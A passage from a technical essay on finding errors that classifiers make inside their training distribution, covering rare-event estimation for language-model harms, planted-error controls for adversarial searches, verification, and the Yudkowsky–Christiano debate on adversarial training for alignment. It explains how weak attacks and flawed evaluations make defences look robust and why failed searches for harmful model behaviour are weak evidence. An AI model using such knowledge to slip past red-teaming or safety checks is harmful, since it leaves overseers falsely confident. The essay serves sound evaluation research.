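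Parulekar and Liu's own method uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. In the digits example, a tester could draw many latent vectors, keep the tenth with the highest scores for "7", and replace the rest with copies of them. The tester would then spread the copies out with small random moves that follow the Gaussian distribution, without letting any score fall below the current cutoff. Each round keeps a tenth of the vectors, so if all the survivors were hits after six rounds, the hit rate would be about one in a million. Parulekar and Liu applied this idea to the internal values of language models. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates carried a much heavier penalty, recombination could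 do better because it tends to overestimate.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with full-sized models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wanted to predict the worst result among many thousands of queries from a test on a few hundred. For each query they measured p, the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour, which can be tiny without being zero. They converted it to a score, −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores:

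log(1/n) = aQ + b,

where Q is the score that only one query in n exceeds. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger n.

Jones and colleagues used tests with 900 queries to forecast the highest probability of dangerous chemical and biological advice across 90,000 queries. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. They also forecast how many queries would exceed a set probability when none or almost none had done so in the test, and were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven.

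This last quantity is very similar to a hit rate. A tester could record the classifier's probability for "7" on a thousand generator outputs and extrapolate from the ten highest scores to estimate the share of outputs that would score above one half. The forecast would fail if the mistakes came from a small, isolated group of inputs that had no effect on those ten scores. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail, and they didn't test what happens when the queries come from a different distribution.

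*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy", but the field is growing quickly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, drawing whole responses from a deliberately unsafe model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) instead uses the original model's internal values to allocate more samples to promising partial responses.

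### Leaving a class out of a text source

Estimates of how often rare harmful responses occur depend on the accuracy of the judge that identifies them. If one response in a million is harmful and the judge also flags one in 10,000 harmless responses, about 99% of the flagged responses are false alarms. A class-exclusion test could look for these false alarms in a text source that contains nothing harmful.

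For the injury classifier, a program could assemble stories from a list of harmless events. A language model trained on stories without injuries would write more natural text, but it might still describe an injury. Context can also change the true label, since "she never woke up" may be harmless in a story about a missed train but not in one about an operation. The tester would also need a looser threshold than the one Ziegler and colleagues used, because at theirs the classifier flags about a quarter of harmless continuations, so finding a false alarm takes no search. The contractors' rewriting was closer to the mirror test, because they had to keep the injury in the text. To keep that test inside the distribution, the tester would leave the original story unchanged and search only among continuations that the generator is reasonably likely to write.

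To test a judge of mathematical solutions, the tester could use problems whose answers a program can check. A language model writes many solutions to each problem, the program discards those with the right answer, and the judge scores the rest. Every solution the judge accepts as correct is a hit. If the judge was trained on the same model's solutions to similar problems, the hits are also in its training distribution. Leakage would come from mistakes in the answer key or from right answers in a form the program doesn't recognize, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2".

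None of the reward-model experiments described here removed the good responses in this way. In ordinary best-of-n, a very high score may be correct, as it was for the sponge against the mussels. When only wrong answers are left, the highest-scoring one is the judge's most serious mistake in the sample.

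## What a found error or a failed search supports

One confirmed error in a class-exclusion test refutes the claim that a classifier makes no errors of that kind. Finding none is much weaker evidence for the claim, because the search may have missed them.

### What a hit refutes

Suppose a tester trains f on a generator's output for all ten digits, stops the generator from producing 7s, and finds a typical latent vector whose image f labels "7". The checks for leakage confirm that the image shows a plain 1. This refutes the claim that f fails only on unusual inputs. It also shows that f can make a mistake on an input that lies on the data manifold, although leaving the manifold may still be the usual cause of mistakes.

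Even a filter that perfectly rejected inputs unlike the training data would let the misclassified input through, because that input comes from the training distribution.

Both conclusions are weaker if f was trained on real images, because G's images may differ from real ones in ways that a filter could detect. The tester can check for this by training a second network to tell real images from G's outputs. If that network rates the hits as no more likely to be generated than G's other outputs, on which f is nearly always right, the artificial look of G's images is a poor explanation for the errors.

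A test error of 1% already shows that a classifier makes mistakes inside its training distribution, so finding one adds little. Finding one is more informative if the classifier is nearly perfect, or if no person would make that mistake.

### How common, close and blatant the errors are

Finding one error doesn't show that such errors are common. To estimate how common they are, the tester can use random sampling or, for very rare errors, a method such as the multilevel splitting that Parulekar and Liu used. How much the rate matters in practice depends on how often people use the classifier. At one error in a billion, a system that handles a million ordinary inputs a day would make such a mistake about once every three years, but someone who can search for an input that causes one could find it sooner.

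The hit rate doesn't determine how close the errors are to ordinary inputs. Many small, scattered error regions can have the same total probability as one large region, but a random input will usually be closer to an error if the regions are scattered. To measure closeness, the tester can start from many random latent vectors and look for the nearest hit to each. If the median distance is far below the maximum that the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality allows (4.75 for a hit rate of one in a million), the errors are scattered. The tester should also report the distances between the corresponding images.

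Whether an error is blatant depends on people's judgments, which can vary with the conditions of the test. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who trained networks to withstand small pixel changes and then searched for larger changes that altered the networks' answers. The changes had a length of up to 30, while two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. They also altered the answers of people who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size did not. A hurried panel might therefore share some of f's mistakes, so the raters should have as long as they like. Agreement among the raters, f's confidence in the wrong answer and, where a program can compute it, the distance to the true boundary help separate blatant errors from hard cases.

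A found error is also evidence about only one trained network. The starting parameters mattered so much for Madan and colleagues' box networks that a claim about a training method requires errors found in several networks.

### When the search finds nothing

If a search finds no hits, f may really make no such mistakes. But the search may also have been too weak, the generator may not produce the images that f gets wrong, or the limit on z may have excluded them.

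The limit is the easiest to check, because the tester can draw random latent vectors and count how many fall within it. If only 40% do, the search provides no evidence about the other 60% of the distribution. It helps to repeat the search with several limits and report each result.

A generator can also leave out some kinds of image found in the real data. This doesn't matter if the claim is only about G's own distribution, but it matters a lot if f learned from real images. The tester can take real test images of the remaining classes and search for latent vectors that reproduce them. Any images that f wrongly labels "7" are the most useful for this. If G can't reproduce those, it is missing a part of the distribution where f is known to fail.

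The strength of the search is the hardest to judge. Researchers have often overestimated it when testing defences against pixel-space attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on making gradients missing or misleading, which stopped the usual attacks without removing the errors. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

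Such failures continued after the 2020 release of AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. About four years later, in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini demonstrated one in a defence published at a top computer security conference. The defence's classifier was right on 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. When Carlini ran the defenders' own attack on a subset of the images, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack that makes a classifier more accurate is probably going in the wrong direction, so Carlini reversed it by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

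Carlini argues in the same talk that if an adversary can't make a model fail, chance won't either. This is true of a competent adversary, but in the demonstration the defenders' attack did worse than no attack at all, so its failure gave no information about whether the classifier would fail by chance.

Two days were enough to tell whether an image defence worked, but Carlini thought nobody knew how to do this for a language model, where the attacker must search over discrete tokens and "harmful" has no exact definition. A failed search for errors in a text classifier therefore deserves even less trust than a failed search through an image generator.

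### Planting an error for the search to find

A positive control is a test in which the right result is known to be positive. For a search, this means planting an error and checking whether the search finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, built such a control for pixel-space attacks. For each test image, it works as follows:

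1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. Draw random images close to the test image, and others at the edge of the distance the attacker may use.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the two groups perfectly, and skip the test image if this is impossible.
4. Run the defenders' original attack on the modified network, starting from the test image.

The classifier now labels the images at the edge differently from the test image, so there is at least one planted adversarial example for the attack to find. Zimmermann and colleagues required an attack to succeed on 95% of the test images. They applied the control to thirteen published defences that stronger attacks could break, and the original attack failed it in eleven cases.

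One of the eleven defences, by Anindya Sarkar and colleagues, had a reported accuracy under attack of 60.15%. The original attack found a planted example only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues discovered that the evaluation code let part of the network change while the attack was running. When they fixed this and increased the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted example every time, and the defence's real accuracy under attack was at most 1%.

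Another defence used a detector to reject suspicious images, but the original attack ignored the detector. An attack that also tried to avoid detection reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%. For such defences, Zimmermann and colleagues add a second control, in which the attack must find an example that the detector does reject. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one of the two controls but is unlikely to pass both.

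Passing the control doesn't guarantee that a search is good, since two flawed evaluations passed. One used a sound attack but aimed it away from the network's own answer instead of the true label, so when the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The control didn't expose this because the modified network starts with no mistakes. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time. A control therefore needs a random baseline, and the tester should run the whole procedure on the control, including the final count of hits.

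A similar control for the class-exclusion test could plant an error with a known hit rate. The tester passes ten million random latent vectors through G and records the values in f's last hidden layer. The tester then picks a weighted sum of those values that is unrelated to 7s and finds the threshold that only ten of the ten million outputs exceed. A copy of f gets a new last layer that answers "7" whenever the sum is above that threshold. The copy has a hit rate of about one in a million, and the search should be able to find a hit.

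This control is fairly easy for gradient ascent, because the sum usually rises gradually as the search approaches a hit. A harder version would keep the score for "7" flat until the search was very close. At the extreme, if a planted error depended on a cryptographic hash of the image, no practical search would find it. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that a control can be too hard as well as too easy. It seems best to plant several kinds of errors and report which ones the search found.

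The success rate on the controls shows roughly how strongly a failed search suggests that there are no errors. Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that f has errors of a certain kind. If the search finds 95% of planted errors, and real ones are equally easy to find, a failed search lowers that probability to about 5%. If it finds only 4% of planted errors, as in the evaluation of Sarkar and colleagues' defence, the probability falls only to 49%.

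### Proof over a whole latent range

Verification software can sometimes prove that no hits exist, which is much stronger evidence than failing to find any. The simplest method starts with a range for each entry of z and computes, layer by layer, the range of possible values for each unit in G and f. If the highest possible score for "7" is below the lowest possible score for "1", no z within those starting ranges can produce a hit. The software divides the latent space into many small regions and tries to show that, in each one, some other digit always scores higher than "7".

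Such a method is sound, meaning it never certifies a region that contains a hit. But it may fail to certify a region that contains none, because the ranges don't record how values depend on one another. If x is between −1 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but arithmetic on the ranges gives a range from −2 to 2. These overestimates build up over many layers.

Verification has mostly dealt with small neighbourhoods of individual test images. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Fijalkow (2019) objected that such proofs guarantee nothing about the rest of the distribution. He proposed defining "global robustness" through a generative model, so that a proof would cover a very large and representative set of images.

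*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) scaled this idea to fairly large networks by restricting the latent vectors to a straight line. Its system, ApproxLine, was an early version of one later called GenProve. A line segment in latent space becomes a chain of segments as it passes through the network, because each unit can bend it. Following every segment exactly soon uses up memory, so ApproxLine encloses groups of short segments in boxes and follows those instead. It also tracks what share of the original line each segment or box represents.

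Mirman and colleagues applied it to a face generator with 74,128 units joined to a classifier with 24,676. In one example, they moved along a line that gradually added a moustache to a face. They proved that the classifier's answers for 30 of 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", stayed the same along the whole line, and that its answer for "no beard" stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line. Unlike the 3/n rule, these bounds don't depend on a random sample and hold with certainty.

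However, a random Gaussian vector has zero probability of falling exactly on a given line in latent space. Much of the line may also be atypical. In 128 dimensions, the midpoint between two random vectors has a length of about 8, shorter than nearly any random draw. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) also works with latent segments. It first adjusts the generator so that independent changes to an image correspond to perpendicular directions, which lets a segment represent one kind of change without the others. It proves that its guarantee is sound only if the verifier and the choice of segment are both sound.

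A proof can cover every image a generator can produce if the generator has few inputs. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2022), Sydney Katz and colleagues trained a GAN to turn an aircraft's state on a runway into a plausible camera image. They joined it to the network that steers the aircraft and proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, a limit it shares with a failed search, so they also measured how well the generator captured the range of plausible images.

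With many inputs, there are soon too many regions to check. Splitting each entry's range in half gives about 4.3 billion regions for 32 entries and 3.4 × 10³⁸ for 128. A box that holds 99.9% of 128-entry Gaussian vectors must also allow each entry to reach about 4.5 in either direction, so its corners have a length of about 51, much longer than typical vectors. A proof over the box must cover these corners, and may fail because of meaningless outputs from G there.

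Leakage would also prevent a proof that f never answers "7", because if G can draw even one real 7 within the limit, a correct classifier must answer "7" for it. The best candidates for a full proof are therefore hand-written programs with a few settings and no way to draw the excluded class.

### Detecting errors on the manifold

A developer who can't remove the errors may still hope to detect them. Li and colleagues propose using a generative classifier to reject inputs with a low probability. This kind of classifier learns a separate model of each class. Given an image x, it computes the density p(x | class) under each model, weights it by how common the class is, and chooses the class with the highest result.

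Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, point out that a density-based detector uses the model's density instead of the true one. The spheres experiment therefore does not necessarily rule out this kind of detection, even though the attack's mistakes had exactly the same true density as any other point. The attack has to move the input to a place where the model is wrong, and whether the detector flags the input depends on the kind of mistake the model makes there.

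For example, suppose the classes are equally common, and a generative classifier rejects any image whose log-density is below −130 under every class. The model of 1s usually assigns images of a 1 a log-density of about −100. An attack finds an image that is clearly a 1, but its log-density is −150 under the model of 1s and −140 under the model of 7s. The classifier would answer "7", but both values are below −130, so it rejects the image. If the values were −115 and −110, it would accept the image and wrongly answer "7".

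Fetaya and colleagues also note that the two spheres share no points. A generative classifier would therefore accept a wrong answer only if its model of the wrong class gave substantial density to a point that class cannot produce.

A filter may therefore catch some in-distribution errors, but only because its model misjudges their density. A perfect density model would see these inputs as ordinary and let them through. A generative classifier built on perfect models wouldn't make these errors, but the more common setup, an ordinary classifier with a separate density model filtering its inputs, remains exposed to them. An attacker can also search for inputs that both fool the classifier and pass the filter, as the broken detector showed. A class-exclusion test of a filtered system should count only the hits that the filter accepts.

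### Projecting inputs back to the manifold

Another group of defences changes suspicious inputs instead of rejecting them. Defense-GAN, from 2018, searches for the latent vector whose generated image is closest to the input and gives that image to the classifier. This should remove faint noise that an attacker has added to a photograph. The method resembles the modified classifier in Fawzi and colleagues' theory.

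The method assumes that the generator can reproduce every ordinary image, that the projection finds the right generated image, and that the classifier is correct on whatever the generator produces. An in-distribution error breaks the last assumption. If the generator can produce the misclassified image x, the nearest generated image is x itself, so a perfect projection returns x unchanged.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found MNIST images that Defense-GAN's generator could produce, that were close to real digits, and that the classifier got wrong. A perfect projection would have left these images unchanged, so the classifier would still have got them wrong. The actual projection sometimes moved them, so they built a second attack on the whole defence, which succeeded 45% of the time. Defense-GAN was the one defence they broke only partly, and some of its resistance came from this error in the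 projection.

Diffusion purification uses a diffusion model for the same purpose. It adds enough random noise to the input to mask the attacker's changes, then removes the noise. DiffPure, the best-known version, appeared in 2022. In 2023, Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim found that stronger gradient attacks reduced its accuracy well below the original figures. DiffPure's random noise and many denoising steps make gradients computationally demanding, so it is easy to test the defense with attacks that are too weak.

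The randomness could help against rare errors, even those on the manifold. Suppose, as a simple model, that the hits are all latent vectors more than 4.75 from the centre in one direction, and that purification replaces z with 0.87z + 0.5ε, where ε is fresh Gaussian noise. The new vector tends to be closer to the centre, so a hit at 4.8 would remain a hit only about 12% of the time, while a hit at 6 would remain one about 81% of the time. The attacker would therefore have to find much rarer errors, since only about one random vector in a billion is as far out as 6 in a given direction. A real diffusion model adds noise to pixels instead of latent vectors, so this example shows only that the benefit is possible.

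### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano

The disagreement over whether such errors can be removed is older than most of these experiments. In 2018, the AI alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about it in comments on a summary of Christiano's research plan. The plan was to train AI systems that help train and check more capable ones, so it depended on learned functions behaving as intended.

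Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learns. These are inputs outside the training distribution that "look like typical members" of it, but on which the learned function departs from what people intended. He predicted that when people began trying to build general AI with competitive machine learning, the training would still leave squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find, and that more computing power, within reasonable bounds, wouldn't remove them.

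Christiano replied that the meaning of "squiggles" was unclear. If a system fails on new inputs, its developers can train it on those inputs and repeat the process. Christiano's best guess about adversarial examples was that getting every slightly altered image right takes a larger network and more data than getting most of them right, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

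Christiano thought it was harder to deal with failures so serious that even a very small number would be unacceptable. Under the proposed solution, the model could leave a wide margin around anything catastrophic. It then wouldn't need to learn the exact boundary that people have in mind, though it would refuse some harmless actions. During training, another system would repeatedly search for inputs on which the model behaves badly. If it kept finding none, Christiano hoped to conclude that the model was safe at most stages of training. Developers could then freeze a promising model and search for much longer.

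Another participant questioned this inference from a failed search, because the searching system might do well on average but fail on the one model that matters. Christiano answered that the searcher would face the current model repeatedly, so failing on it would count as poor average performance. This reply works only if training can reveal the searcher's failures, which it can't do when nobody finds the error. Planting errors would partly solve this, since the developers would know when the searcher missed one. Christiano also accepted that the plan fails if no system can be trained to search well.

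A class-exclusion test makes part of the dispute measurable by defining inputs that "look like typical members" as those with typical latent vectors and images that people find ordinary. Blatant hits would support Yudkowsky if they kept turning up in larger networks trained on more data, even after repeated training against fresh searches. The results would support Christiano if hits became rarer, farther from ordinary inputs and harder for people to judge, while the search still passed its controls. A failed search is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, because his prediction concerns errors that a powerful intelligence could find. A proof that no such errors exist anywhere in the latent range would be much better evidence.

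The existing results partly support each position. With unlimited data, the quadratic network on the spheres no longer made errors, and the Squiggles network made few in-distribution mistakes outside the hard cases. Both results fit Christiano's prediction. But the box networks needed almost a hundred times as much data in 100 dimensions as in 20, which suggests that getting "enough data" could be infeasible for some tasks. In Dunn and colleagues' experiment, retraining stopped a search through a fixed generator but not an attacker who could keep changing the generator.

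*Ironing Out the Squiggles* tentatively sides with Christiano, mainly because of the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues. If attacks on a robust network also change what people see, the network's boundaries must be fairly close to human ones. One commenter replied that adversarial training seems only to patch symptoms, for example by making a network rely less on certain features. The commenter also raised doubts about using it for AI alignment, where developers would need correctly labelled training examples and a model of what the attacker can do. Gaziv and colleagues used pixel changes, so their experiment is indirect evidence about errors inside the distribution. Progress against pixel-space attacks has also been slow. Carlini said that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 had plateaued, and the 71% that Salvatore and colleagues reported in 2026 is only about five points above the best figure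 in Zhang and Evans's 2021 paper.

Christiano's margin allows a model to refuse harmless actions, so many false alarms are acceptable. A class-exclusion test that leaves out "catastrophic" would mostly find these acceptable errors. The mirror test, which searches catastrophic inputs for any that the model accepts, matters most because it is the one that could refute the plan. The closest evidence is Ziegler and colleagues' injury classifier, which had a wide margin but still missed a few injuries in ordinary samples, most of them arguable cases.
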